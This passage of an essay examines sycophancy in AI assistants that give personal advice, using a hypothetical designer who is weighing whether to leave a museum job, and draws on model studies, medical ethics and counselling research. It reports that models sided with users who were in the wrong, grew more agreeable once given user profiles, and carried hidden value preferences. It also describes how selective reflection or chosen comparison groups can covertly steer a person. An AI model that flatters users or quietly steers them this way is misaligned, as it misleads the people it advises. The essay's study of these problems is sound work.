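Kelley and Riedl also used 250 conflicts from the Reddit forum that supplied Jain and colleagues' scenarios, again choosing people whom readers had blamed. In their tests, a persona made the replies warmer but did not change how much responsibility the models assigned to the user. Jain and colleagues found that a profile raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of agreement by 45 points. The results may differ mainly because of the instructions, though the teams also tested different models and measured blame differently. Jain and colleagues told the model to use the profile, while Kelley and Riedl supplied the persona without comment. In the Meta study of 14 models,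 a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points on average, which falls between the two results.

A good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on another, even for models from the same developer. GPT-5.1 did not become significantly more agreeable when given a memory profile, but the later GPT-5.4's balance score fell from 76.2 to 10.3 when it assessed philosophers for someone with a known opinion. None of these experiments included a model as recent as Claude Fable 5.

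Machine graders add some uncertainty, but human judgment isn't a perfect standard either. The grader that Jain and colleagues used matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time, while the annotators matched one another only 75.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 84% to 90% between people and their grader, but those people were checking scores and explanations the grader had already given, which probably made it easier to agree. Only the students in the political test judged answers against their own views, and they can tell better than any grader whether an explanation matches their politics.

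The most important difference from the designer's case is that these profiles mostly describe traits. Learning that the designer is introverted and conscientious may give an assistant reason to change its tone, but seldom its verdict on whether she treated a friend badly. An experiment that adds traits can therefore show that a model changes its verdict when it shouldn't, but it can't test whether the verdict changes, as it should, when the person's values or their weights change. GoalPref-Bench gives the model only one goal and never varies how much the person cares about it.

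### A supplied profile and an answer to a question

None of these studies randomly assigned assistants either to ask people about their values before advising them or to advise without asking. Wang and colleagues list PrefDisco among related benchmarks. It tests how well models discover preferences in invented scenarios, but by their account it doesn't test how changing a preference affects the answer.

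An answer to a question differs from a profile in several ways. A profile usually reaches the model as a finished description before the conversation starts, while the designer answers after hinting at what she wants to hear. Her answer also depends on what the assistant asked, and it is in her own words, though the wording may matter less. When Kelley and Riedl rewrote their personas from the first person into the third, Qwen3 235B became more open to an opponent's view in 82.5% of comparisons, compared with 84.5% for the original wording.

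Even so, the experiments support some cautious predictions about an assistant that asks users what they value. It will probably be warmer and more tentative afterwards, since that was the most consistent effect of personal information in Kelley and Riedl's tests. It may leave out options that don't fit the first value the person names. If the person later objects to its advice, a story from her own life will probably change its answer more than a general argument would. The strength of these effects will depend on the model and on its developer's instructions for using personal information.

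The experiments don't show whether asking would make an assistant more likely to confirm what a user already leans toward. Even with no information about the user, the models that Jain and colleagues tested sided with people who were in the wrong in 30% to 73% of their replies. An assistant that asks the designer nothing still has evidence that she wants to leave, but little other information about her. If it asked and she said that security came first, it would have a reason, based on her own values, to advise her to stay.

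## Serving a person's values without endorsing the choice

Suppose the assistant does ask, and the designer says that security and independence matter to her equally. Staying at the museum then scores a full point higher than leaving on the weighted sum, but she still wants to leave. Telling her to stay might seem presumptuous from an assistant that has known her for ten minutes, and since it is her life, perhaps an adviser should go along with her choice.

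### The argument for deference

The case for going along with her has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The decision is hers.
2. Advice should serve her values.
3. An adviser has no standing to question those values.
4. So the advice should follow what she says.

The first premise is true, in that nobody else may resign for her or stop her from resigning. But she can still be wrong about what galleries pay, and a friend who corrects her on that doesn't infringe her right to decide. OpenAI's 2025 rule and Forethought's draft both accept the premise, yet only Forethought's draft has the adviser give a verdict. The premise therefore doesn't determine what an adviser should say before she decides, though its consequences are clearer afterward. If she decides to resign against the assistant's advice, the assistant should stop arguing and help her write the letter.

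The second premise needs an exception for values that would lead someone to harm others, but that exception hardly matters here. It is harder to say which values the premise refers to. Her wish to leave may have shaped the weights she reports today. Advice could serve the priorities she reports today, those she would have reported in the spring, or those she would hold after more thought. A deferential adviser picks today's, because picking any others would mean doubting her, which the third premise rules out.

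That premise is a convincing objection to ranking other people's values, since no expertise can establish how much a steady income should matter to a stranger. But an adviser can question a value without judging it. The assistant can ask whether she would still put independence first after a winter without work, and leave the answer to her. An adviser also needs no special standing to point out that two things she has said conflict. And even a strict version of the premise covers only her values, so the assistant can still correct factual mistakes she makes about freelance income.

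Suppose, though, that all three premises are true in their strictest form, so the assistant may neither judge her values nor ask about them, and must apply her weights exactly as she gives them. It must still advise her to stay, because she weights security and independence equally. None of the premises mentions which option she hopes it will recommend. The conclusion seems to favour leaving only because "what she says" could mean either what she says matters to her or what she says she would like to do. The premises support following only the first. Advising her to leave would put her wish ahead of her values, which the second premise rules out.

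If her wish were the best measure of her values, as a defender of deference could argue, there would be no point in asking about them, and the only good advice to anyone would be "do what you want". But people often seek advice because they suspect that what they want may not suit them. Still, her wish may point to a value she hasn't named, and the assistant can ask about that.

### Four models of doctor and patient

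Doctors have long faced the same problem. Emanuel and Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992) describes four ideals of how a doctor should treat a patient's values. All four allow for the patient's autonomy but define it differently.

| Model | The patient's values | What autonomy means | The doctor's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and shared with the doctor | Agreeing, now or later, to what is best | Guardian |
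| Informative | Fixed, and known to the patient | Control over the choice | Technical expert |
| Interpretive | Half-formed and conflicting | Understanding oneself | Counsellor |
| Deliberative | Open to revision through discussion | Moral self-development | Friend or teacher |

Their main example is a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer, recently divorced and back at work, for whom the benefit of chemotherapy is in dispute. Four doctors with the same evidence give her different advice about chemotherapy. The paternalistic doctor tells her that a few months of hardship are worth the possible extra years. The informative doctor gives her the survival and recurrence figures and offers to enrol her in a clinical trial if she wants. The interpretive doctor talks with her about her life, concludes that radiotherapy suits her and chemotherapy doesn't, and asks whether that is a fair reading. The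 deliberative doctor urges her to join a trial, for the quality of care and to help future patients.

A *paternalistic* assistant would tell the designer to keep her job, because a pension is hard to replace and a child needs a steady income. In terms of f(w, x, l), this advice depends on the facts x and the assistant's own idea of a good life, but not on her weights w or her leaning l. It can flatter her only by coincidence, but it imposes a way of living on her. Emanuel and Emanuel defend this model only for emergencies, and a decision to resign usually isn't one.

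An *informative* assistant would report what galleries pay and how long her savings would last, then draft her resignation letter if she asked for one. It may still confirm her leaning without recommending anything, because people tend to interpret even a fair list of facts in favour of the option that is already ahead, and this assistant would never ask how she interpreted them. Emanuel and Emanuel object mainly that the model assumes people know what they want. They also point out that people have second-order desires, or wishes about their own wishes. The designer may want to leave and also wish that the committee meetings bothered her less. An assistant that supplies only facts can't help her decide which of those wishes to act on.

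The *interpretive* model is the closest to an assistant that asks about values. Such an assistant might tell her that she seems to want more control over her days without lying awake over the rent, suggest a four-day week, and ask whether it has understood her. Emanuel and Emanuel worry that a doctor with little time or skill will present the doctor's own values as the patient's, and that an overwhelmed patient will accept them. An assistant that has learned to please could instead present her leaning as her values, perhaps by telling her that freedom has always been central to who she is. She might well agree with either description, so the assistant's asking whether it has understood her is a weak safeguard.

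A *deliberative* assistant would also argue about how much her values should matter. It might try to persuade her that she ought to care more about security while her son depends on her income. Emanuel and Emanuel prefer this model because they think autonomy requires people to examine their values and affirm them on reflection. To distinguish persuasion from imposition, they cite Plato's contrast between a doctor who gives slaves orders and one who prescribes for free people only after persuading them. They concede that a deliberative doctor may sometimes lapse into paternalism. An assistant could also use this model to give her existing wish to leave a moral endorsement, by arguing that courage is the more admirable value.

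The deliberative doctor also works under limits that a career adviser doesn't have. The doctor discusses only values related to the illness, and patients expect doctors to favour health. Almost any value can bear on a career, and none is similarly expected to come first. Patients can also choose a doctor partly for their values, as when a pregnant woman looks for an obstetrician who doesn't order every prenatal test, whereas users seldom know which values an assistant favours.

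Emanuel and Emanuel allow for different models in different circumstances. They recommend the interpretive model for patients whose values are clear but conflict. One example is a 65-year-old woman who had decided against more chemotherapy if her leukaemia returned, but relapses a few months before the birth of her first grandchild. They accept the informative model at a walk-in clinic, where the doctor sees the patient only once and can't get to know her values. The designer fits both descriptions, because her values conflict and the assistant may know her only from one conversation. The assistant therefore has good reason to interpret her values, but should present its interpretation as a guess.

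### Applying a user's criteria or questioning them

Philosophers have had a similar debate about software that gives moral advice. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed a system that takes moral criteria from its user, gathers the relevant facts and recommends the option that best meets those criteria. They argue that people often fall short of their own standards because they lack time and information. A shopper who cares about animal welfare, for example, may choose eggs by the picture on the box.

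They based the adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", who knows every non-moral fact and judges without self-interest, emotion or inconsistency. Their version has no complete morality of its own, apart from some basic filters, such as ones against advice to kill or steal. It tells users what they ought to do if they hold certain principles. For people who can't state their principles, it could ask questions and work out rules from their answers.

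If the designer used such an adviser, its advice would be close to f(w, x), which leaves out her leaning, l. Her hopes couldn't sway the advice, but the adviser would accept her weights, w, as given, even if her leaning had already shaped them.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, raise two objections. First, the user is too passive. After choosing the criteria, she can only accept or reject the result, and if the machine broke down she might reason no better than before. Second, the system doesn't encourage her to question her values. She could change her criteria at any time, but Lara and Deckers doubt she would, especially if she thought her decision came from a reliable machine.

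Lara and Deckers propose an assistant that starts without a list of values. The user gives the first answer and has the final say, and in between the assistant tests her reasoning, as Socrates might. If the designer said that she should resign, it might check her belief that galleries hire all year. It might ask whether independence means choosing her hours, choosing her projects or having no manager. It could point out that she has called security important but left it out of her reasons. It would also warn users about conditions that impair judgment, such as hunger or lack of sleep, which could help someone writing a resignation letter late at night. It could then advise the designer on how to carry out whatever she decided.

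Giubilini and Savulescu had already answered part of this criticism. They expect their adviser's recommendations to surprise users at times, and think this would make them reflect. They give the example of someone who wants to do as much good as possible and learns that this means giving away most of their income. That person might give more, accept a milder version of the advice, or decide that the principle was too demanding. The adviser could also suggest other values, or describe what admired people had done in similar situations.

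That reply works well if the designer's weights favour staying. She expects to be told to leave, is told the opposite, and has to reconsider either her wish or her weights. But if her wish to leave has already shifted her weights far enough, the adviser tells her to leave, and nothing prompts her to reconsider. Lara and Deckers's objection is strongest here, because their assistant would examine her reasons whether or not she liked the answer.

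Their proposal has problems too. They want algorithms that keep the assistant from favouring particular values or ethical theories, but the assistant would press users to make their judgments consistent under one ultimate standard and alert them when they depart from common sense. A person may reasonably refuse to reduce family and independence to a single standard. The assistant would also have to choose which statements to examine, and its choice could favour one side. The shopper may only want help choosing the right eggs, without being taught moral reasoning. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, nevertheless argues that AI could improve people morally better than human teaching does only if it aims to strengthen their ability to decide reflectively, rather than to influence their behaviour directly.

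The designer could use both proposals, with questions while she is still working out her weights and a reliable calculation once she has settled them. Both papers predate chatbots that can hold such a conversation, so they are arguments about design and provide no evidence of how users would respond.

### Which adviser people would ask

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested whether people prefer an adviser that shares their values or one that recommends the option those values favour. They measured the values of 121 people in the US and UK with a 21-item questionnaire. Each participant then read eight dilemmas, each setting two values against each other, and saw replies from three AI advisers. They chose the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

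One dilemma is close to the designer's. A senior finance worker with two children has an offer of an art residency, but would have to quit immediately. For a participant who scored higher on self-direction than on security, the three replies were roughly these:

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices, all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same option, same value | Take the residency | Your life should reflect your own choices | 31% |
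| Same option, other value | Take the residency | Your family needs you in work that keeps you healthy | 29% |
| Opposite option, same value | Stay in the job | Choosing your own path includes refusing to let others rush you | 40% |

The most popular adviser reasoned from a participant's main value but recommended the opposite option. Its lead of about eight points over the fully matching adviser is unlikely to be chance. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative perspective based on what they care about. Studies such as Cheng and colleagues' found that people prefer to hear that they were in the right, so this would be encouraging for anyone designing an assistant to disagree with users.

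However, the "opposite" option was opposite only according to the questionnaire scores. Park and colleagues assumed that the higher-scoring value favoured one option, and did not base the advisers on what participants would have done. Some participants probably preferred the option that their scores counted against. Only one adviser recommended that option, while two recommended the other, so people who preferred the other option were split between two advisers. Together those two received 60% of the choices. The same figures could have resulted if people simply chose the option they liked, then the adviser who gave the better reason for it.

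Another possible explanation is that some participants liked having a kind reason to do what suited them. Most participants, 107 of the 121, put concern for others above personal success, so in the four dilemmas about that conflict, the most popular adviser usually recommended the more self-interested option for unselfish reasons. For example, it told a pianist to charge a friend for playing at her charity event because honesty would protect the friendship. Park and colleagues found a stronger preference for this adviser in those dilemmas than in the ones about independence and security, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

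The preference weakened when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, such as apologising to a friend or screening job applicants. They could consult an adviser, have it draft a message for them to review, or let it act for them. Compared with the first part of the study, preferences shifted by 12.9 points towards the fully matching adviser, and participants no longer reliably preferred either one. They wanted no adviser in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% about drafting and 38% about acting. The tasks were new and participants didn't see what the advisers would say, so the AI's greater autonomy can't fully explain the shift.

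The choices were hypothetical, and none of the dilemmas was the participant's own. The questionnaire measured how much people cared about each value in general, but not how much weight they would give it in a particular decision. The study shows that people don't automatically reject advice against the option their general values seem to favour. Park and colleagues didn't test whether someone like the designer would welcome advice against the option she actually wants.

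### The values an assistant brings with it

Defenders of deference also argue that an assistant that challenges people has to decide what to challenge, and may do so according to its own values. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, looked for such values using 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, 1,760 of them about careers. They used GPT-4o to identify the main value behind each option, and grouped these values under growth, security, achievement and connection. They then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose one option in each dilemma, without explanation.

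For each pair of values i and j, R(i, j) is the share of dilemmas between them in which the model chose the option behind i. The overall winning rate of a value is the average against the other three:

R(i) = [R(i, j) + R(i, k) + R(i, l)] / 3

All three models chose connection least often and favoured growth over security. They chose growth more often, and security less often, in career dilemmas than in dilemmas from a forum for women seeking advice. The most common conflict on the career forum was between stability and growth, much like the designer's choice between the museum and freelancing.

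Suppose an assistant with this tendency always adds 0.6 to the score for leaving. If the designer's weight on security is 0.33, staying should win by 0.3, but the assistant tells her to leave. She is pleased, and the advice looks sycophantic. A colleague with the same weights who hopes to stay gets the same advice, and to her it looks like an imposition. A test that changes the user's leaning could miss this bias because the advice stays the same. A test that changes her values could also miss it, because the advice still changes if the weights change enough.

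The experiment doesn't establish that the models were wrong to favour growth. A winning rate above one half is not a bias in itself, since many people who ask a forum about leaving a job may have good reasons to go. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an option seldom serves a single value, and that forced choices from a few models may not generalise. The models are older, and they might have chosen differently if they had known how much each value mattered to the person asking.

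The objection also applies to a deferential assistant, which still estimates how secure freelancing is and decides whether to mention a year's unpaid leave. A preference for growth could affect both judgments without anyone noticing, whereas the designer can see an open challenge and reject it. The assistant can limit the influence of its own values by starting from hers. For example, it can hold her to her own standard by saying, "You told me security matters, but your plan has no income for January." Telling her that people her age should take more risks would add a value she never mentioned.

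One doctor with strong views affects a few thousand patients, who can look for another doctor. A widely used assistant can push far more people in the same direction, and Chen and colleagues worry that this will make the values behind people's decisions more uniform. Developers therefore have a reason to measure and correct a model's own preferences, which could still influence the designer even if the model didn't comment on her plan.

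### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both companies reject complete deference but also warn against taking over the user's decision. Anthropic sets out the character and conduct it wants from its model in *Claude's constitution*. The January 2026 text tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to consider their long-term wellbeing, and it treats avoiding flattery as part of that concern. It also describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

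OpenAI's October 2026 rewrite of the Model Spec warns against both chasing approval and second-guessing what people want. It lets a model suggest that a harder choice might serve the person's deeper commitments. The February 2025 edition was more permissive, allowing polite pushback when a request ran counter to the user's best interests. The newer version is narrower because an assistant has to learn the designer's commitments from her, while it could form its own view of her best interests.

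The companies therefore give somewhat different reasons for resisting flattery. A rule based on wellbeing could lead an assistant to tell the designer that freelancing would be bad for her, even if her weights favoured it. Anthropic's warning against paternalism limits how far Claude should go in doing this. A rule based on her commitments gives the assistant less reason to overrule her weights, but also less reason to doubt them when her leaning has shaped them. In Emanuel and Emanuel's terms, both companies seem to want roughly an interpretive adviser, with some freedom to deliberate.

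Both sets of rules appear to let an assistant tell the designer that her own priorities favour the museum, then help her resign if she still wants to. They help less with advice that subtly overstates how secure freelancing is, the gap that Ye and colleagues pointed out in May. The rules describe what the companies intend, and Anthropic concedes that Claude's outputs may not always follow them.

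## How counsellors use a client's values to challenge

An assistant that tells the designer her own priorities favour the museum is doing something counsellors have done for decades. Counsellors ask clients what matters to them partly to understand them, and partly because the answers often conflict with each other or with how the client lives. A client who notices such a conflict may rethink a plan without anyone calling it bad.

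### Acceptance and approval

Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who developed client-centred therapy, thought people could largely find their own way. *Client-Centered Therapy* quotes his central hypothesis that individuals have "vast resources for self-understanding" and can draw on them in the right climate. In 1957 he listed six conditions for therapy to work, which *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus* (Eelen, Depreeuw and Van Den Bergh, 2018) summarises from the sceptical position of behaviour therapists. The client and therapist must be in a relationship, and the client must be at odds with himself or herself. The therapist must be genuine, feel unconditional positive regard for the client and understand the client's point of view, and the client must notice this. Rogers held that these conditions were sufficient whatever the client's problem.

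*Unconditional positive regard* means accepting clients whatever they say or do, without necessarily approving of their plans. A Rogerian counsellor would be equally warm whether the designer stayed or left, so the warmth wouldn't steer her towards either choice. An assistant that calls her brave for wanting to leave is offering approval, since it presumably wouldn't have called her brave for wanting to stay.

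Even Rogers didn't respond equally warmly to everything a client said. Truax (1966) analysed recordings from one long, successful therapy conducted by Rogers. Judges rated excerpts for nine kinds of client behaviour, and for how empathic, accepting and directive Rogers was in response. His responses varied with five of the nine kinds, which they would not have done if he had been fully nondirective. For example, he responded more favourably when the client showed insight and when the client's way of talking resembled his own. Four of those five kinds of behaviour changed during the therapy, compared with one of the other four.

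This was a single client, and people in successful therapy may gain insight whatever the therapist rewards. But the result fits experiments from the same period, in which a listener's well-timed "hm-hm" changed what people talked about. Eelen and colleagues consider some of those studies naive because the experimenters assumed that the same sign of approval would work on everyone, but they accept that therapists steer. Rogers conceded that nobody can be totally nondirective, according to *Humanistic Therapies*, a psychology textbook chapter. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (2026) examined 1,573 therapy sessions and found that therapists' empathy and exploration were linked, weakly but consistently, to what clients disclosed next.

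Reflective listening, in which a counsellor repeats the gist of what a client has said, can favour one side even though all the content comes from the client, because the counsellor can't repeat everything. Suppose the designer makes ten remarks, six in favour of leaving and four in favour of staying, and the assistant reflects five of the six and one of the four. The share in favour of leaving rises from 60% of what she said to 83% of what she hears back. Every reflection is accurate, but she will probably go on to say more about the remarks the assistant reflected.

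### Motivational interviewing step by step

Motivational interviewing uses this selectivity on purpose. The psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983 as a way of counselling people with drinking problems, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) traces the method partly to a surprising result. Miller had trained nine counsellors in the same behavioural treatment, and three supervisors ranked them by how much empathy they showed. The rankings accounted for two thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later. That figure is shaky because there were only nine counsellors, but it was far larger than the differences between the treatments Miller had set out to compare.

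Miller kept Rogers's empathy but steered the conversation towards change. The counsellor listens for *change talk*, which is anything the client says in favour of changing, and encourages more of it. When the client argues for carrying on as before, which is called *sustain talk*, the counsellor responds respectfully but doesn't ask for more.

Asking about values is one way to bring out change talk. Suppose a client is a father who drinks most evenings and isn't sure he wants to stop. The counsellor may hand him a pack of cards with a value on each, such as the 83-card set that Miller and colleagues produced in 2001. He sorts the cards into three piles by importance, then ranks the few that matter most. If he puts being a good father first, the counsellor asks why he chose it and what it looks like on an ordinary day, and only then asks how his drinking fits with it.

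He might answer that he is often asleep on the sofa by the time his daughter wants a story. He has now found a *discrepancy*, a gap between what he does and what he values. Westra and Aviram treat developing discrepancy as one of the method's three core skills, along with expanding change talk and "rolling with resistance", which means not arguing back. The counsellor reflects the gap back to him in his own words, rather than telling him that he is failing as a father, and asks what else he has noticed and what would be different if he drank less. He supplies the reasons, and if he sounds ready, they make a plan together.

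If a client says that he works hard and deserves a drink, the counsellor treats this as one side of his mixed feelings about drinking. A US government manual for clinicians, SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), describes resistance as an expression of ambivalence and warns against treating it as a trait of the client. Getting the client to list reasons to change is not enough, though. Miller and Rose report that the amount of change talk didn't predict whether people changed. The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein analysed recordings of sessions and found that abstinence over the following year was associated with commitment language that grew stronger during the session. Clients' wishes and reasons predicted their commitment but didn't directly predict abstinence.

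The father's own value sets the standard, but the counsellor still chose the question. A counsellor who wanted him to keep drinking could have asked whether a beer after work makes him more patient with his daughter.

### The same questions in either direction

*Motivational Interviewing in the Treatment of Psychological Problems* (2025) describes the method as a way to help people who are considering some action to identify their own goals, motivations and plans, with respect for their autonomy. The designer is considering an action, so she fits that description. An assistant could use the standard questions to lead her toward either job:

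| What the assistant does | To draw out reasons for leaving | To draw out reasons for staying |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how a value fits her situation | "How well does the museum fit with putting independence first?" | "How would freelancing fit with the security you mentioned?" |
| Follows up when she rates leaving 6 out of 10 | "Why a 6 and not a 3?" | "Why a 6 and not a 9?" |
| Asks her to look ahead | "What will your week be like in five years if you stay?" | "What will January be like if no gallery calls?" |
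| Reflects a remark | "The meetings leave you little time of your own." | "You'd be sorry to lose the pension." |

After the rating, counsellors know to ask clients why their number isn't lower, because answering leads them to defend the reasons for change. Asking why it isn't higher would lead them to defend the reasons against it.

This kind of direction seems to have an effect. In New Zealand, Sellman and colleagues (2001) compared motivational interviewing with nondirective client-centred counselling, each added to the usual treatment for alcohol dependence. Both gave clients an empathic listener, and the main difference was that counsellors using motivational interviewing deliberately brought out reasons for change. Six months later, the clients who had received motivational interviewing had lower rates of heavy drinking, while those who had received nondirective counselling did no better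 than people who had only the usual treatment.

Steering is fairly easy to defend when a man has come for help with drinking that is damaging his health, but much harder to defend in the designer's case. Clinicians use *equipoise* to mean deliberately choosing not to steer a client toward any option, usually because none is clearly better. It suits choices such as whether to adopt a child, whether to donate an organ or which of several cancer treatments to have, and medical decision aids are based on a similar idea. A counsellor can stay in equipoise while privately preferring one option and correcting a client's factual mistakes.

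### Why pros and cons aren't neutral

To stay neutral, or in equipoise, counsellors usually use a *decisional balance*, in which they and the client explore the pros and cons of each option with equal attention. Benjamin Franklin recommended a similar method to the chemist Joseph Priestley in 1772. Franklin would divide a sheet of paper into two columns, add reasons over three or four days because different ones came to mind on different days, and strike out those that cancelled each other.

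Counsellors often included a decisional balance in motivational interviewing, and Miller and Rollnick had encouraged this by defining their method as "exploring" ambivalence. By 2013 they had dropped that phrase and separated the exercise from the method. Miller argues that a counsellor who wants to promote a change should evoke the client's reasons for it, and should use a decisional balance only to stay neutral. In a trial of 509 heavy-drinking students, Carey and colleagues (2006) had found that motivational interviewing alone reduced drinking, but did no better than the control conditions when a decisional balance was added. They suspected that the exercise had reminded students of what they enjoyed about drinking.

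Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012) ran four experiments that are closer to the designer's situation. They compared people who had already decided to pursue a personal goal with people who were still deliberating, and had both groups think about the good and bad consequences of pursuing it. This made the undecided people less committed to the goal and those who had decided more committed. Nenkov and Gollwitzer think the people who had decided were defending their decision by giving too much weight to the pros.

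A balanced list of pros and cons might therefore weaken the designer's wish to leave if she is still undecided, but strengthen it if she has privately made up her mind. An assistant can hardly tell which from one message. If it follows OpenAI's 2025 rule and weighs pros and cons instead of giving a verdict, it could make a user more confident in a decision she had already made.

### Inviting people to challenge themselves

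Gerard Egan's textbook *The Skilled Helper*, used to train counsellors since 1975, treats challenge as a distinct skill. Helpers can challenge a client's *blind spots*, which are things the client fails to see or chooses to ignore, and which keep the client from dealing with a problem or noticing an opportunity. Some blind spots come from ignorance or self-deception, but many come from not having thought something through. The designer, for example, has counted the afternoons she would have with her son, but perhaps not the weekends she would spend at trade fairs.

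Egan also tells helpers to challenge unused strengths more than weaknesses. Suppose the designer has spent years getting committees to agree on exhibition budgets. A helper might ask why she has never used that skill to negotiate fewer meetings or a four-day week. She could also use it to get better fees from galleries, so the question doesn't favour either job. It is easier to accept than a list of her oversights.

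Egan thinks challenges work best when they invite clients to challenge themselves. The helper first shows some understanding of the client, then offers the challenge tentatively and leaves the client to do something with it. Egan wants clients to clarify their values and act on them, and he warns helpers against using challenge to impose their own values.

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach was less tentative. In experiments described in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), students at Michigan State University ranked 18 values and then saw that earlier students had ranked freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter suggested that students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. The students also saw that supporters of civil rights demonstrations tended to rank equality higher than opponents did, and could compare all this with their own rankings.

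Students who went through this *self-confrontation* moved equality up their rankings, and the effect was still detectable more than a year later. They were also more likely than a control group to respond when the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, wrote to invite them to join. Rokeach thought the change came from self-dissatisfaction. A student who wanted to be fair-minded and had ranked equality near the bottom could relieve this dissatisfaction by caring more about equality.

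But a student could also have resolved the conflict by ranking freedom lower, or by deciding that the two values don't compete. Rokeach had chosen which pair of values to highlight, which comparison groups to show and how to interpret the gap. An assistant could do the same to the designer by telling her that people who are happy in their careers tend to rank independence above security, or that people with young children tend to rank security above independence. Both statements might be true, and she would probably feel she had discovered something about herself, even though the assistant had picked the group that made her feel out of place.

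### Confrontation and later drinking

American addiction treatment once relied on much harsher confrontation. *Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (2007) quotes a 1983 newspaper account of an executive whose colleagues surrounded him, criticised his work and threatened to fire him unless he got help. When he tried to deny that he had a drinking problem, the medical director told him to shut up and added, "Alcoholics are liars, so we don't want to hear what you have to say".

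Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, tested whether a counsellor's manner matters. They offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up on their drinking and randomly assigned them to a confrontational counselling style, a client-centred style or a waiting list. The same counsellors used both styles. In the confrontational style, they tried to persuade clients that they needed to change and confronted any resistance. Clients who got the client-centred style voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance as those who got the confrontational style.

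Overall, drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and was still down a year later. The two styles didn't differ in their overall effect, but the more a counsellor had confronted a client, the more that client was drinking after a year, with a correlation of 0.65.

That correlation would account for about 42% of the variation in drinking, but it comes from at most a few dozen people. The researchers assigned the counselling style at random, but how much counsellors confronted clients within that style depended partly on how each session went. Counsellors may have confronted the clients who argued most, and those clients may have been likely to drink more anyway. The comparison between the randomly assigned styles is better evidence. It shows that confrontation makes clients argue back, which Miller, Benefield and Tonigan found to predict poorer outcomes, but it doesn't establish that confrontation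 makes them drink more.

Motivational interviewing has a good record in larger trials, though less impressive than early results suggested. Hettema, Steele and Miller (2005) pooled 72 trials and found an average benefit of 0.77 standard deviations shortly after treatment, which fell to 0.30 at follow-ups of up to a year. Lundahl and colleagues (2010) pooled 119 studies and found a benefit of 0.28 standard deviations over weak comparisons such as waiting lists. By that estimate, the average client who received motivational interviewing did better than about 61% of the comparison group. Against other specific treatments, the difference was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

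Motivational interviewing can save time. In Project MATCH, an American trial with 1,726 clients, four sessions of a treatment based on it did about as well over three years as 12 sessions of either of two other treatments. But Miller and Rose list trials that found no benefit, including some for smoking, drug use and eating disorders. They also list trials in which the method worked at some clinics but not at others.

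These trials mostly measured how much people drank, smoked or exercised, or whether they stayed in treatment, and the researchers knew which result they hoped for. There is no such measure for whether the designer should resign, so we can't use the average benefit of 0.28 to estimate how much a values conversation would improve her choice. A trial for decisions like hers might record how people feel about their choice some years later, and whether they regret it.

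### When a value makes bad news easier to hear

Asking clients about their values may also make them more receptive to being challenged afterwards. In *self-affirmation* experiments, people write for a few minutes about a value that is important to them and then read unwelcome information, usually on a topic unrelated to that value. The psychologist Claude Steele theorised that people reject such information to protect their sense of being good and capable, and that they need this protection less when reminded of another part of their lives in which they live up to their values. Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) found that women who drank coffee were more willing to accept an article about a health risk from caffeine if they had first affirmed an important value.

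Most effects of this kind are small. Epton and colleagues (2015) pooled 144 tests and found average effects of 0.17 standard deviations on accepting a message, 0.14 on intending to change and 0.32 on behaviour.

Affirmation can also make people more defensive, particularly when it concerns the quality they are trying to protect. Blanton and colleagues (1997) had students write essays against funding services for disabled people, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to feel compassionate. Students who were told that a personality test showed they were compassionate shifted their opinions further toward the essay, apparently to justify having written it. Praise for creativity reduced the shift. The effect of affirmation also depends on timing. Briñol and colleagues (2007) found that affirmation before a persuasive message made people examine the arguments less carefully, while affirmation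 afterwards made them rely more on the thoughts they already had.

If the assistant tells the designer how much she has always valued independence and then mentions the pension, the praise could easily make her surer that she wants to leave, because she has been thinking about it for months and independence is the value behind that wish. Mentioning a different part of her life, such as the friends she has stood by, might make the pension easier to discuss, though it would sound odd in a conversation about a job. The experiments used private writing exercises, so it is unclear whether a remark from a chatbot would have either effect.

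### Two replies to the designer

A confirming reply could use everything the designer has said about her values:

> You've been clear that independence comes first and that you want to be there when your son gets home. Freelancing gives you both. You don't want to decide out of fear, and it sounds as though you already know what you want. Leaving looks like the right move.

A challenging reply could start from the same values:

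> You put independence first, and after weeks full of meetings I can see why. You also said security matters, so what is the least you could earn next year without lying awake over it? Freelancing would also mean more afternoons with your son but fewer weekends, because of the trade fairs. Would you make that swap? If you still want to freelance after thinking about this, I'll help you plan it.

The first reply mentions security only as fear, which makes any further question about money look timid. It also presents "freelancing gives you both" as a fact, though galleries may set her hours and trade fairs will take her away from her son. The second reply accepts that security matters to her and asks her to say how much. It also points out a conflict within one of her values, because family time includes both afternoons and weekends. She might answer that she could live on very little and that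 her son loves trade fairs, which would make leaving look better than before.

The second reply is also one-sided. Both of its questions concern drawbacks of leaving, and an assistant could use them to talk her out of resigning as easily as the first reply talks her into it. The assistant should also challenge a colleague with the same values who hopes to stay, perhaps by pointing out that she puts independence first but has never asked to be let off a committee. If it questioned each woman only about the option she favoured, their leanings would still shape the conversation, by pushing each of them away from that option.

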